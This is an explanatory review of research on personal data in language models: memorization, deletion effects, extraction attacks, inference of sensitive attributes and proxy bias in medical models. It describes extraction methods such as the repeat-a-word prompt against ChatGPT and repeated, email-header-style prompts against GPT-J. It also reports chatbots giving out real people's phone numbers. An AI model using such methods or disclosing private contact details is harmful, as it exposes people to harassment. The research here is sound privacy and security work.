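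Rewriting also requires giving the rewriter the unredacted records, which a strict exclusion rule may forbid. A hospital could run a small open model itself to avoid sending them to an outside company, but the protection is weaker. When the researchers attacked the fine-tuned Qwen model, 24% of the planted drugs still ranked first if Qwen3.5-4B had done the privacy-aware rewriting, compared with 5% if GPT-5.5 had. Even GPT-5.5 occasionally let a drug through. Among the 20 drugs with 16 copies each, the attacked model had a 0.5% chance of producing the most exposed one and practically no chance of producing the next.

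### How deleting some people's data can expose others

An organisation may delete data only for people who ask, or use a filter that catches most but not all email addresses. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) studied what happens to the addresses that remain. They inserted addresses from the Enron emails into Wikipedia text, each exactly once, and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on the result. They then prompted the model with 25,000 short snippets from the web and searched its output for addresses from the training set.

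In one experiment, researchers deleted every address that a fine-tuned GPT-2 XL had revealed, then fine-tuned the original GPT-2 XL again on the remaining data. Given the same prompts, the new model revealed addresses that the old one had not. The researchers repeated the process, and it took four rounds of deletion before no more addresses appeared. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones.

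Training involves some randomness, so two models trained on identical data can reveal different addresses. To check for this, Borkar and colleagues retrained the model five times with nothing deleted. In every trial, the models retrained after a deletion revealed more new addresses than the models retrained without one.

The likely explanation is that memorization is relative. Suppose that, after the words "write to John at", a model gives John McCarthy's address a probability of 40% and John Williams's 35%. The researchers always took the model's most probable continuation, so an attack like theirs would find only McCarthy's address. If the developer deletes that address and retrains the model, Williams's becomes the most probable, and the same prompt reveals it. Consistent with this, the addresses that surfaced after a deletion already had low perplexity in the first model, close to that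 of the addresses it had revealed. Earlier researchers found the same pattern in image classifiers and called it the onion effect, because removing one layer of memorized examples exposes the next.

Deletion is still useful. McCarthy's address is gone, and after four rounds the prompts extracted nothing. But fulfilling a deletion request changes the risk for people who did not make one, and an audit done before the deletion will not show whose risk will change.

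Adding addresses also led models to reveal more of the ones already there. The researchers trained ten models, the first on a tenth of the addresses and each later one on the previous model's addresses plus another tenth. The model trained on half of the addresses revealed 57, and the model trained on all of them revealed 283. Every training set included the first tenth, yet the last model revealed over seven times as many addresses from that tenth as the first model did. By this measure, a filter that removes most addresses would make the remaining ones safer, even though deleting a few can expose others.

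The same study found that a model can start to reveal an address long after training on it, which the researchers call assisted memorization. They saved copies of the model at intervals during training and found addresses that a later copy revealed but an earlier one did not, although the address had not occurred again. These made up as much as a third of the memorized addresses. The trigger was usually later text that shared part of the address, such as the same first name. When the researchers removed text containing those names and repeated the training step, the model no longer revealed 167 of 177 such addresses. The effect also depended on which text came next. When they replaced the later text with fresh samples for four of the addresses, the model revealed the address in only about 36% of the trials.

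A model that reveals no identifiers in testing might still reveal an address from its earlier training after a developer fine-tunes it on new text, even if that text complies with every exclusion rule. All the models in these experiments trained on at least some addresses, so the experiments test only partial exclusion. They also did not measure how the deletions affected the models' usefulness.

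### Planted biographies and complete exclusion

The experiments described so far concern fine-tuning, which takes much less computing to repeat than pre-training. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) pre-trained models with 1 billion or 8 billion weights on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. They trained a standard version of each model on the web text alone, and a second version on the same text with planted passages, including biographies of invented people. Each biography gave nine details, such as a birthday, a university and an email address, and the researchers planted it 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, chosen at random.

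The standard models approximate a perfect exclusion rule as closely as an experiment can. They were never trained on the biographies, so any correct answer they give about an invented person is a guess. Models trained with and without the planted text performed about equally well on general benchmarks, which suggests that leaving it out did not reduce general ability.

When the 8-billion-weight model trained on 100 billion tokens had processed a biography 16 times, an attacker who knew most of the other details could identify a missing one almost every time. An attacker who knew only the name did much worse. The number of copies mattered less for the models trained on 500 billion tokens, which memorized the same biographies less well. The models also memorized some types of detail more readily than others (email addresses and occupations differed, for example), so a test on one type of data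 is a poor guide to another.

Deleting exact duplicates would not have solved the problem. Wei and colleagues also trained models on reworded versions of each biography instead of identical copies, and attackers could still recover the details. For heavily repeated biographies, the larger of these models was even more vulnerable to an attacker who knew only the name. It had apparently learned the facts about each person independently of the wording.

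When the researchers planted the passages only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had forgotten them. When they planted the same passages in the last quarter, the model memorized more than when they spread them evenly through training. They recommend putting sensitive text early in training if it must be included. This advice calls for caution, because Borkar and colleagues found that some addresses their models had forgotten came back when later text contained overlapping words.

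Wei and colleagues also planted chat logs in which users revealed their interests and circumstances without stating them as a profile. The models did little better than chance when asked to pick a username's profile from ten options. When asked to pick the username that matched a profile, again from ten options, their best result was 34%, where chance is 10%. The models had memorized the chats, so this weak link between a person and a description came from text that an exclusion rule could have removed.

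### Which of the missed details a model memorizes

If a filter misses 2% of the phone numbers in a set of documents, those numbers become rare items in text that is otherwise easy to learn from. Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, found that this is a bad position to be in. They split a training set at random into two halves, fine-tuned one model on each, and compared the probabilities that the two gave to each sensitive token:

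advantage = log p(token | model trained on it) − log p(token | model trained on the other half)

Both models learn what phone numbers look like, so that knowledge doesn't explain why one would predict a particular applicant's number better than the other. Only one model trained on that number, and if it predicts the number much better than the other model does, it has memorized the number.

The researchers applied this measure and several others to student essays, invented job applications and clinical cases. Memorization increased with smaller training sets, higher learning rates (larger adjustments to the weights at each step) and longer training. Developers usually stop training when the model's predictions on text held out of training stop improving. Stopping at that point removed much of the memorization, but it protected rare details least, because the held-out score depends mostly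 on the ordinary text around them.

In an experiment with invented job applications, a model memorized random numbers far better when they were mixed with ordinary applications than when it was trained on them alone. In 20 of the 2,000 training examples (1%), the right answer was an applicant's "favourite number", a random four-digit number that appeared nowhere in the application, so the model could only memorize it. When the researchers trained on those 20 examples alone, the held-out score stopped improving after one pass through the data, so training ended early. When they mixed the 20 with ordinary applications, the score kept improving for several more passes, and each pass gave the model another chance to memorize the numbers.

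This appears to contradict Borkar and colleagues, whose models revealed fewer of the same email addresses when the training set contained fewer addresses overall. The difference could be because Borkar and colleagues made the same number of training passes each time. It could also be because their addresses shared names and domains, so learning some could help the model learn others, whereas the favourite numbers had nothing in common. On this evidence, a phone number that scrubbing misses may be more exposed than the earlier calculation assumed, while a missed email address with a common first name may be less exposed.

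TRAP is also the name of a defence that uses the same comparison. During training, it adds a penalty whenever the model's advantage on a token rises above a threshold:

loss = −log p(token) + w × max(0, advantage − threshold)

If w is 1, the model stops learning from a token once the token passes the threshold. If w is greater than 1, training pushes the token's probability back down. The penalty needs no list of categories or labels, so it could in principle keep a model from memorizing a made-up drug or a village rumour that a filter would leave in. In the job application test, it reduced memorization of the 20 numbers almost to the level of an untrained model, and the model's predictions on ordinary text became only slightly worse. Differential privacy gave similar protection but with several times the prediction error.

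A drawback of the method is that the finished model learns directly from only half of the data. In these tests, it still balanced privacy and accuracy better than rival defences that used all of the data. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues have not tested it against an attacker who adapts to the penalty. They also did not include a scrubbed version of the training text, so it is unknown how much the penalty would add to a good filter.

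## Extraction from released models and the dispute over what it shows

Researchers who train their own model know what went into it, but outsiders testing a released model have to show that each phone number or email address it produces is real and that the model learned it from its training text instead of guessing. The second is much harder to show. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues addressed this by training two models on different halves of the data and comparing them, but nobody outside OpenAI can compare ChatGPT with a copy trained on everything except one person's number.

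### Early extractions from GPT-2 and ChatGPT

Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, generated 600,000 passages from GPT-2, picked out 1,800 that looked memorized, and confirmed that 604 of these were copies of training text. Of the copies, 46 named people outside the context of major news stories, and 32 contained contact details, half of them for private individuals.

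Two years later, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After many repetitions, the model sometimes stopped repeating it and produced training text instead. With about $200 of queries, they extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages, and about 17% of the outputs they tested contained memorized personal data.

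OpenAI has since blocked that trick. Developers now train chatbots to refuse many requests for private details. Many chatbots also search the web, so a phone number in an answer may never have been in the training data. Because the big developers do not publish their training text, researchers who want verified counts tend to test older open models. They often use GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights that the research group EleutherAI released in 2021. It was trained on the Pile, which includes the Enron emails.

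### How repeated queries raise extraction rates

In *PII-Scope*, Nakka, Frikha and colleagues (2024) argued that most tests underestimate leakage because they query the model only once about each person. They tested GPT-J on people who appear in the Enron emails, trying to extract email addresses for 308 of them and phone numbers for 436. For the email test, they chose people whose domains (the part after the @) were all different, so an attacker could not copy the domain from someone else's address.

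The attacks differ in what the attacker knows. An attacker with only a name can prompt the model with "The email address of [name] is" and let it continue. An attacker who already has some other people's addresses can put those in the prompt first as examples. The strongest attack uses the exact text that comes before the address or phone number in the training data. The researchers repeated each attack hundreds of times with different wordings, examples or random choices among the likelier next tokens. They then fine-tuned GPT-J on the Enron emails for two passes and attacked it again.

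| What the attacker has | Pretrained, one query | Pretrained, many queries | Fine-tuned, one query | Fine-tuned, many queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email: name only | 3% | 14% | 21% | 58% |
| Email: name and other people's addresses | 8% | 23% | 28% | 60% |
| Email: the preceding training text | 16% | 39% | 50% | 73% |
| Phone: name only | 0.2% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 11% |
| Phone: the preceding training text | 4% | 12% | 29% | 62% |

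"Many" means 440 queries per person for the attack that used other people's addresses and 256 for the other attacks. The paper reports the 39% figure as 34% in another table, but the pattern is the same. Results were similar for Pythia, another open model trained on the Pile.

A success here means the right answer appeared among the hundreds of outputs. The attacker would still have to identify it, though sending a test email costs almost nothing. Nakka and colleagues also simulated an attacker who tests addresses this way and uses each confirmed one to improve the next round of attacks. Over ten rounds, the success rate on the pretrained model rose from 4–7%, depending on the wording, to 8–10.5%.

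Small changes in wording made a large difference. Of four prompts that gave only a person's name, the most effective imitated the header of a forwarded email, which is how many of the addresses appear in the Enron collection. An organisation that tests its model with one plainly worded question could therefore find almost nothing and wrongly conclude that the model is safe.

The phone numbers are the most informative part of the table because a name contains no clue to a phone number. With only a name and 256 attempts, the attacker got the numbers of about two of the 436 people from the pretrained model and about 49 from the fine-tuned one, and guessing cannot plausibly explain the 49. The email figures are harder to interpret. Everyone in the test was in the training data, so there is no comparison group to show how many addresses the model could have guessed.

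The same problem affects a test of scrubbing in the study. Nakka and colleagues attacked two versions of Meta's LLaMA 7B, one fine-tuned on the original Enron emails and one on a scrubbed copy. With a name and 256 queries, they extracted 30% of the addresses from the first and 17% from the second. Scrubbing clearly helped, but the 17% does not measure how often it failed, because the model may have learned those addresses during pre-training or guessed them, rather than learning them from text the scrubber missed.

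### The argument that most leaks are guesses

The strongest sceptical case comes from Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* They argue that a correct answer is evidence of memorization only if the prompt did not give most of it away. To test this, they measure how much of the answer is already in the prompt:

overlap = (longest run of characters that the detail shares with the prompt) / (length of the detail)

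The measure ignores capital letters, spaces and punctuation. For an email address, the researchers drop the ending, such as ".com", calculate the overlap separately for the parts before and after the @, and average the two, weighting each by its length.

Suppose the prompt is "name: Tamsin Orrowby, email:", which becomes "nametamsinorrowbyemail" without spaces and punctuation. Here are the scores for two invented addresses she might have:

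| Address | Before the @ | Domain | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| tamsin.orrowby@gmail.com | 13 of 13 characters | 4 of 5 | 17/18 ≈ 0.94 |
| kestrel88@example.org | 1 of 9 | 2 of 7 | 3/16 ≈ 0.19 |

The prompt contains nearly all of the first address, including most of "gmail", because the word "email" contains "mail". The researchers suspect that this overlap makes models more likely to produce Gmail addresses. A model that produces the first address may have learned only that people often use their names at Gmail, but one that produces the second was almost certainly trained on it.

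Luo and colleagues applied the measure to three multilingual models called mGPT, with 560 million, 1.3 billion and 13 billion weights. All three were trained on mC4, a public collection of web text, so the researchers could check whose details it contained. They collected names, email addresses and phone numbers from pages in 32 languages.

Given the 100 tokens before each detail, the largest model correctly completed 527 email addresses (1.1% of those tested) and 118 phone numbers (0.2%). For email addresses, the average overlap was 0.90 for correct completions and 0.50 for incorrect ones. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. The success rate for email addresses was close to zero when the overlap was below 0.5. For many of the correct phone numbers, the prompt already contained a fax number or extension that differed by only a digit or two.

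Given only a name, the model produced the right email address in 0.06% of cases and almost never the right phone number. About 80% of the correct addresses were at Gmail. In languages that do not use the Latin alphabet, the model succeeded only if the prompt gave the name in Latin letters. The few correct phone numbers were all Russian, and in each case the prompt included an email address that contained the digits.

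The most persuasive evidence is a comparison with 16,826 cases from outside the training data. For these, the success rate rose with overlap almost exactly as it did for people whose details the model had trained on. The model cannot have memorized addresses it never processed, so it must have guessed the ones it got right, and there is little reason to explain its similar success on the training data differently.

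The researchers also tried prompts that named nobody, such as "Please list some personal email addresses." They generated 20,000 continuations in each language for each type of detail. The largest model's output included 140 real email addresses and 2,074 real phone numbers, less than 0.3% of the details it generated. The researchers call this negligible, which is fair as a rate, but calls to 2,074 working phone numbers would disturb many people. Some matches could be chance, since a large web collection contains many phone numbers.

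Finally, they ran eight kinds of membership inference attack. They scored each one by the probability that it ranks a random training passage above a random new one, where 0.5 is chance. The average scores were between 0.50 and 0.60. When set to wrongly flag only 1% of new passages, the attacks correctly flagged between 1.3% and 1.7% of the training passages. Lukas and colleagues had far more success, at 96%, but they attacked a fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning typically makes several passes over a small collection, whereas a single page in a huge web crawl usually has little influence.

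### How far the sceptical case extends

Luo and colleagues are right that counts of correct email addresses exaggerate memorization. Furukawa and Oprea also found that a model could guess some addresses before they fine-tuned it on those addresses. But a high overlap does not prove that the model guessed. It could have memorized Tamsin Orrowby's Gmail address even if it could also have worked it out. Excluding high-overlap cases removes the doubtful evidence, but also some cases of real memorization.

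The mGPT models are also small and old by 2026 standards, and larger models tend to memorize more. But size cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-J leaks far more than the largest mGPT model with fewer than half as many weights. In *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) gave seven open models the 200 tokens before each email address, phone number or Twitter handle in a sample of English web pages from the Pile. GPT-J correctly completed 726 of 4,695 email addresses (15%) and 495 of 3,000 phone numbers (17%). Llama 3.2 3B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, completed 7% and 13%. Meta has not disclosed whether these pages were in its training data.

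Nazare and colleagues' prompts could contain the same giveaways, such as a name or a fax number, but they also translated the prompts into French, German, Italian and Spanish. Translation normally leaves names and digits unchanged, so if GPT-J had been copying digits from the prompt, it should have produced nearly as many correct phone numbers in French. It still produced phone numbers in response to 1,547 of the French prompts, but the number of correct ones fell from 495 to 18. The most likely explanation is that most of the 495 depended on the exact English wording, as memorized text would. GPT-J trained mainly on English, so weaker French may account for part of the fall.

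Rewording the prompts in English avoids that difficulty. For email addresses and Twitter handles, correct answers fell to between a quarter and a third of the original number. A guess based on a person's name should still be correct when the surrounding text is paraphrased, so guessing could explain perhaps a third of these leaks, a much smaller share than in Luo's tests. The estimate is rough because a paraphrase can also remove a real clue, such as a username that occurs twice on the page.

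Multilingual models repeated more of their answers when the prompts were translated. Llama 3.2 3B still completed 59% of the email addresses and 29% of the phone numbers when the prompts were in French. Nazare and colleagues attribute this to internal representations shared across languages, though a model that guessed correctly in one language would also do so in another. In either case, a developer who tests for leaks only in English will miss some of the prompts that trigger them.

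GPT-J also leaks addresses when the prompt contains no name. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment that gave the model an email header with the sender, recipient and subject left blank. Over 5,000 attempts, the replies contained an average of 374 different addresses from the Enron emails. A few may be chance combinations of common names, since Enron's staff addresses usually took the form firstname.surname. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that prompts supply most of the answer.

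The two sides agree more than their conclusions suggest. Luo and colleagues studied only pre-training and say that fine-tuning may carry its own risks, and the highest extraction rates in *PII-Scope* come from fine-tuned models. For pretrained models, the results differ so much between mGPT and GPT-J that neither model's results reliably predict those of an untested model.

A low average can conceal a few people who are badly exposed. The detailed results of Luo and colleagues include some correct answers that the prompt did not give away. The 13-billion-weight model completed one Belarusian email address with an overlap of zero and one English phone number with an overlap of 0.20. These are two cases among tens of thousands, and the overall rate is tiny, but a low average does not protect the owner of that phone number or someone whose number appears on hundreds of copied pages. Models memorize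 such repeated details far more readily, but most people in a sample of ordinary web pages have details that appear only a few times.

### Correct guesses still do harm

Suppose a former partner who is harassing Tamsin Orrowby asks a chatbot for her email address and gets the right one. The harasser can then message her whether the model memorized the address or guessed it. A correct guess may add little to what the harasser could have done alone, since anybody can try a first name and surname at Gmail. The guess matters more if the chatbot presents the address as fact or picks the right one from a dozen plausible formats.

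A model can guess a person's email address correctly even if the developer deleted every copy of it before training, because the model has learned from millions of other addresses how people tend to form them. Such a guess is therefore not evidence that an exclusion rule failed, and an auditor who counts every correct address as a miss will blame the filter for guesses it could not have prevented. A fairer test would also ask the model about people whose details were never in the data and subtract its success rate for that group.

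A developer could just as easily make the reverse mistake, showing that its model only guesses and presenting this as proof that the model protects privacy. The finding would be good evidence about the training data, but the answer would still contain Tamsin Orrowby's address. To prevent that, the developer has to control the output, for example by making the chatbot refuse to give private contact details wherever they come from.

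### Phone numbers from chatbots in 2026

None of the extraction studies described above tested a chatbot that companies were selling in 2026. Furukawa and Oprea did extract email addresses from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only after fine-tuning the model on data that contained them. Much of the public evidence about current products comes from journalists and the people they interviewed.

In May 2026, Eileen Guo reported in MIT Technology Review that chatbots were giving out people's real phone numbers. The University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers* (2026) notes that the article covered ongoing research by Yael Eiger, Meira Gilbert and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva, who study how people can use chatbots to find personal information. The article described a software developer in Israel who began to receive customer service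 calls because Gemini was giving out his number.

*ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (Novak, 2026) describes a test that suggests such numbers can come from sources other than the training data, which is commonly assumed to be their origin. Novak, a journalist at Gizmodo, asked five chatbots for his own phone number. ChatGPT gave an old address and a number he had used for many years before moving to Australia. Both appeared in a PDF of a public records request he had sent to a US agency in 2016, and that PDF was apparently ChatGPT's source. When he asked for another number in California, ChatGPT gave him one belonging to a different Matt Novak.

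The answer appears to have come from live search. The details match one obscure document, and Novak describes ChatGPT as searching for the answer. He did not repeat the test with search turned off, so memorization remains possible, but his account can be explained without it. If the answer did come from search, no training filter could have prevented it.

Grok, Claude, Perplexity and Gemini all refused to give Novak's number, even when he told Grok that it was a matter of life and death. But Perplexity, which masked his email address, gave out his username on Signal, a messaging app. Gemini would not supply a phone number for his name, but when he typed in a number that he gives out freely and asked whose it was, it named him. One person's test of five products cannot establish how often they refuse, but it shows that a control can block one way of asking and miss another.

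Pérez Colomé (2026), in *El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono la IA no...*, reports that Fernando, a 39-year-old Spanish engineer, received at least eight calls or messages between August and October 2026 from people who thought he was a business. An angry customer of an online pharmacy wanted a refund and sent him a screenshot in which Gemini Flash gave Fernando's number as the pharmacy's WhatsApp contact. Others wanted a used mountain bike, a laser treatment or a car wash. When Fernando could confirm the source, it was usually Gemini Flash, but in one case ChatGPT had given his number to a Russian man looking for work as a cook.

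The link between Fernando and these businesses was false, but the number was real. Purely random invention cannot explain why it kept coming up, because Spanish mobile numbers have nine digits and start with 6 or 7, which leaves more than 100 million possibilities. The number might appear on a web page that both systems find when they search, or in text that both models were trained on. It might also fit a pattern that models tend to produce when they make up a number, much as people who need a fake number often write 123456.

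Each explanation needs a different remedy. If the models memorized the number, a training filter could help. If they find it through search, the companies would have to block the page or the answer. If they are making it up, the number may not be in any data that an exclusion rule could cover, and only a check on the output would stop the calls. Asking the same questions many times with web search turned off would help separate these causes. If the number stopped appearing, search would be the likely source. If it kept appearing, an outsider would still need access to the training text to tell whether the models had memorized the number or made it up.

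## Inferring a sensitive attribute that was left out

Religion, health and ethnicity, unlike phone numbers, tend to correlate with where people live, what they buy and how they write, so a model can often infer them from data that an exclusion rule allows. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), an early paper on discrimination by algorithms, calls this redundant encoding, meaning that a record holds the attribute both in its own field and, less visibly, in other fields.

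### Why deleting a field leaves its information behind

Let S be the excluded attribute and X the data left in. The rule forces the model's output to be a function of X alone, so Y = f(X). Mutual information, written I and measured in bits, is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A theorem called the data-processing inequality then gives:

I(S; Y) ≤ I(S; X)

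A calculation on the remaining data X can reveal as much about the excluded attribute S as X contains, but no more. X contains no information about S only if the two are statistically independent. General knowledge, such as the fact that levodopa treats Parkinson's disease, does not raise this limit, but it helps a model get closer to it.

Suppose a lender has customers in two districts of 1,000 people each. In Northside, 900 belong to a religious minority, and in Southside 100 do. The lender deletes religion from its records but keeps the district. Anyone who guesses that everybody in Northside belongs to the minority and nobody in Southside does will be right about 1,800 of the 2,000 people, or 90%. Half of all customers belong to the minority, so the deleted field contained 1 bit per person. The district still carries more than half of that:

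I(S; X) = 1 − (−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits

Deleting the district too may not help much, because weak clues can be combined. If eleven other details each independently indicate the right answer 70% of the time, a majority vote is right 92% of the time. Real clues overlap, so the gain is usually smaller. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives examples of both kinds of leak. A name on a résumé can reveal gender by itself, and a browsing history can reveal it through a combination of visits.

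### Inference from text

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave nine language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer eight attributes. GPT-4 did best, with 85.5% of its first guesses correct. It was right about sex 98% of the time, location 86% and income 63%. In one of the paper's examples, a user complains about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 infers that the user lives in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual turn.

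The researchers then ran the comments through a Microsoft tool and deleted every place, organisation, date, age, number and person it detected, including words such as "husband". GPT-4's accuracy on location fell to 55%. When a comment had more or less stated the attribute, accuracy across the attributes tested fell from 85% to 44%, so the deletions prevented many inferences. For the attributes that human readers had found hardest to work out, accuracy fell only from 69% to 62%, but this comparison covers just 23 of the 1,184 labels.

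Staab and colleagues established the right answers by reading the Reddit comments themselves, with help from forum names and web searches, so their test includes only attributes that a person could infer. They also chose forums where people were likely to reveal such attributes. Their figures therefore do not mean that GPT-4 could locate 86% of Reddit users.

Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, avoided the first problem by asking people to report their own attributes. They collected the full ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B removed every message it judged to state the user's age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. The same model then tried to infer three attributes from the remaining messages.

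| Attribute | F1 of the model | F1 of always guessing the largest group |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Age bracket | 0.51 | 0.23 |

The country result is weaker evidence against exclusion rules than it appears, because the filter did not target places. The paper's introduction describes removing named entities, but its methods section describes that step as part of a separate audit, so messages that named a city may have remained. Many Brazilian users could also be identified as Brazilian by their Portuguese. Gender is a fairer test because the filter targeted statements about it.

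The model's errors followed stereotypes. It treated technical questions as a sign that the user was male or Western, and fluent English as a sign that the user was American. It identified only half of the women as women, and placed none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in that age group. If a woman in Lagos who writes software kept her gender private, a system that relied on the model's guess might treat her as a man.

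Political opinions, which the GDPR also protects, can be inferred from text about other subjects. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, asked GPT-4o whether Reddit users were Republicans or Democrats, using only their comments in forums that were not about politics. Its F1 was 0.61 using comments from one forum, compared with 0.50 for chance. When the researchers combined the forums and kept only the model's most confident predictions, F1 rose to 0.80. On a debating site, F1 reached 0.69, and political alignment was easier to infer from arguments about religion than from those about sport or music. The Reddit users had all won approval in a partisan forum, so they were probably easier to classify than most people.

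A few posts may be enough to reveal an attribute. In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) built a system that infers attributes with GPT-4o and identifies the posts behind each inference. They tested it on real Reddit comments after removing those in which users disclosed their age or sex. It was right 85% of the time, and the posts it cited made up about 3% of a typical user's history. Given only those posts, GPT-4o was right 52% of the time, compared with 7.5% for the same number of random posts. A person could therefore reduce the risk considerably by deleting a few posts. However, an organisation using this method to find those posts would first have to infer the attribute that its rule forbids it to process.

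Checking posts one at a time can also miss sensitive attributes that are revealed by several posts together. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What Your Posts Reveal*, created 50 fictional social media users based on patterns observed in 318 real accounts. Only 8% of the leaked attributes appear outright in the fictional users' posts, while 63% emerge only when somebody combines several posts, such as a delivery screenshot and a photo of a station. The researchers chose these proportions, so the figures do not show how often this happens on real platforms.

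How well a model can infer an attribute depends heavily on how much text it has. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, asked Kimi K2.6, a large open model, to infer seven attributes from single conversations between real people and chatbots. It did better than always guessing the most common answer for gender and English proficiency, but not for age, education, marital status, ethnicity or religion. A company that discards each conversation when it ends therefore gives a model much less text to draw inferences from than one that keeps years of history.

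### Race in medical scans

Radiologists generally believe that nobody can tell a patient's race from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict patients' self-reported race. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random member of a group above a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect. The researchers also tested whether obvious differences between patients could explain the results.

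| What the model received | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.91–0.99 |
| Chest CT scans | 0.87–0.96 |
| Mammograms | 0.81 |
| Body-mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Diagnoses alone | 0.52–0.61 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and build together | 0.64–0.65 |

None of these confounders was nearly as predictive as the images. The predictions remained accurate when the researchers used scans from a single hospital or a single type of machine, and when they removed information about bone density. Even images reduced to 4 × 4 pixels gave better-than-chance predictions. In most cases a ninth of the image was nearly as good as all of it, so a hospital could not solve the problem by blacking out one part of the scan.

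Later researchers questioned what the models were detecting. Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, trained models on ultrasound videos of the heart. On videos from a hospital outside the training data, the models predicted sex with an AUC of 0.85 but race with only 0.63 to 0.71. When the researchers varied how strongly age or sex correlated with race in the training data, the AUC for race ranged from 0.53 to 0.85. The models apparently detected age and sex and used them as proxies for race.

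In X-rays, some clues to a patient's race come from how staff take the picture. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cite one study in which the patient's position contributed heavily to race prediction, and another that predicted race from the mix of grey levels alone. *RadDiff* (2026) also found that differences between groups' X-rays were mainly procedural rather than anatomical. In heart MRI scans, *An investigation into the causes of race bias* traced the signal largely to fat under the skin and image artefacts outside the heart.

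These replies are good reasons not to treat race as something visible in the body. They do not make the exclusion rule effective, because a hospital that deletes the race field but keeps the scans still has much of the information about race, whether it comes from anatomy or from how staff position patients. The source of that information does affect the remedy. A hospital can standardise its procedures or crop the images, and a model that relies on one hospital's practices may fail at another.

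A model that could learn race also does not necessarily use it. Sutariya and Petersen trained models to diagnose disease, then tested how well race could be predicted from the features those models had learned. The AUC was 0.64, far below that of models trained to predict race. Cropping the images to the lungs lowered the AUC from 0.62 to 0.59 at a second hospital, and diagnosis was only slightly less accurate. However, Yuzhe Yang, Haoran Zhang and colleagues found that the models best at predicting demographics also had the largest fairness gaps, according to an MIT news article republished by Everyday AI. That correlation suggests, but does not prove, that some models use demographics as a shortcut.

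Ordinary tables of numbers can also reveal a sensitive attribute that was left out. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) found in *Bias in vital signs?* that models can learn patients' race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

### Stating an attribute and acting on it

A system that infers an attribute may state it, as when an assistant tells a receptionist that Ilona Varga has Parkinson's disease. It may also act on the attribute without stating it, by treating people differently based on a proxy, a feature that correlates with the attribute. If the lender refuses everybody in Northside, it turns down 90% of the religious minority and 10% of everyone else, without mentioning religion in any of its letters.

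A chatbot can refuse to state such guesses, but the models Staab and colleagues tested in 2023 refused only 0% to 11% of requests, depending on the company. Refusals also don't prevent decisions made through a proxy, because a model may make those without writing anything about the person.

Neplenbroek and colleagues looked for this in chatbot advice by adding a question, such as what salary to ask for, to real conversations and comparing the answers given to different groups. The largest significant gap in recommended salary between groups was $571 a year, and on yes-or-no questions the most distinct groups got different answers to at most 2.5 questions in 50. Recommended salaries varied by as much as $20,000 between individual conversations. The topic of the earlier conversation predicted the advice better than the user's demographics did. Topics correlate somewhat with groups, so they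 can act as proxies, but most of the variation in this test was arbitrary rather than the result of a hidden judgement about race or gender.

Larger gaps appear in medical models. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) tested 117 models that detect findings such as pneumonia in chest X-rays. None received the patient's race. At one hospital, the false positive rate (the share of X-rays without the finding that a model wrongly flags) differed significantly between racial groups in 107 of the models. The typical gap between the highest and lowest groups was 12 percentage points.

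The researchers also trained some image models on X-rays paired with doctors' reports, after deleting 14 words for race and sex, along with every age written in digits. The same pattern of racial differences remained. The models ranked sick and healthy patients about equally well within each group, so the differences arose at the shared cut-off for calling an X-ray positive. Lotfinia and colleagues caution that such differences do not establish their cause, so the result does not show that the models inferred race and acted on it.

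### A cancer model with and without race

*Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (Khor, Haupt and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches using the records of 4,230 patients in California who had surgery for bowel cancer. One model predicted recurrence without race or ethnicity. Another included race and ethnicity and allowed their effect to vary with the stage of the cancer. Each flagged patients whose predicted risk of recurrence within three years was at least 5%.

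| Group | Missed recurrences, race left out | Missed recurrences, race included | False alarms, race left out | False alarms, race included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 7.9% | 69.1% | 64.1% |
| Black | 8.3% | 7.0% | 65.0% | 74.9% |
| Hispanic | 12.0% | 9.2% | 70.0% | 75.7% |
| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 10.0% | 1.6% | 64.4% | 81.9% |
| All patients | 7.2% | 7.3% | 68.2% | 69.9% |

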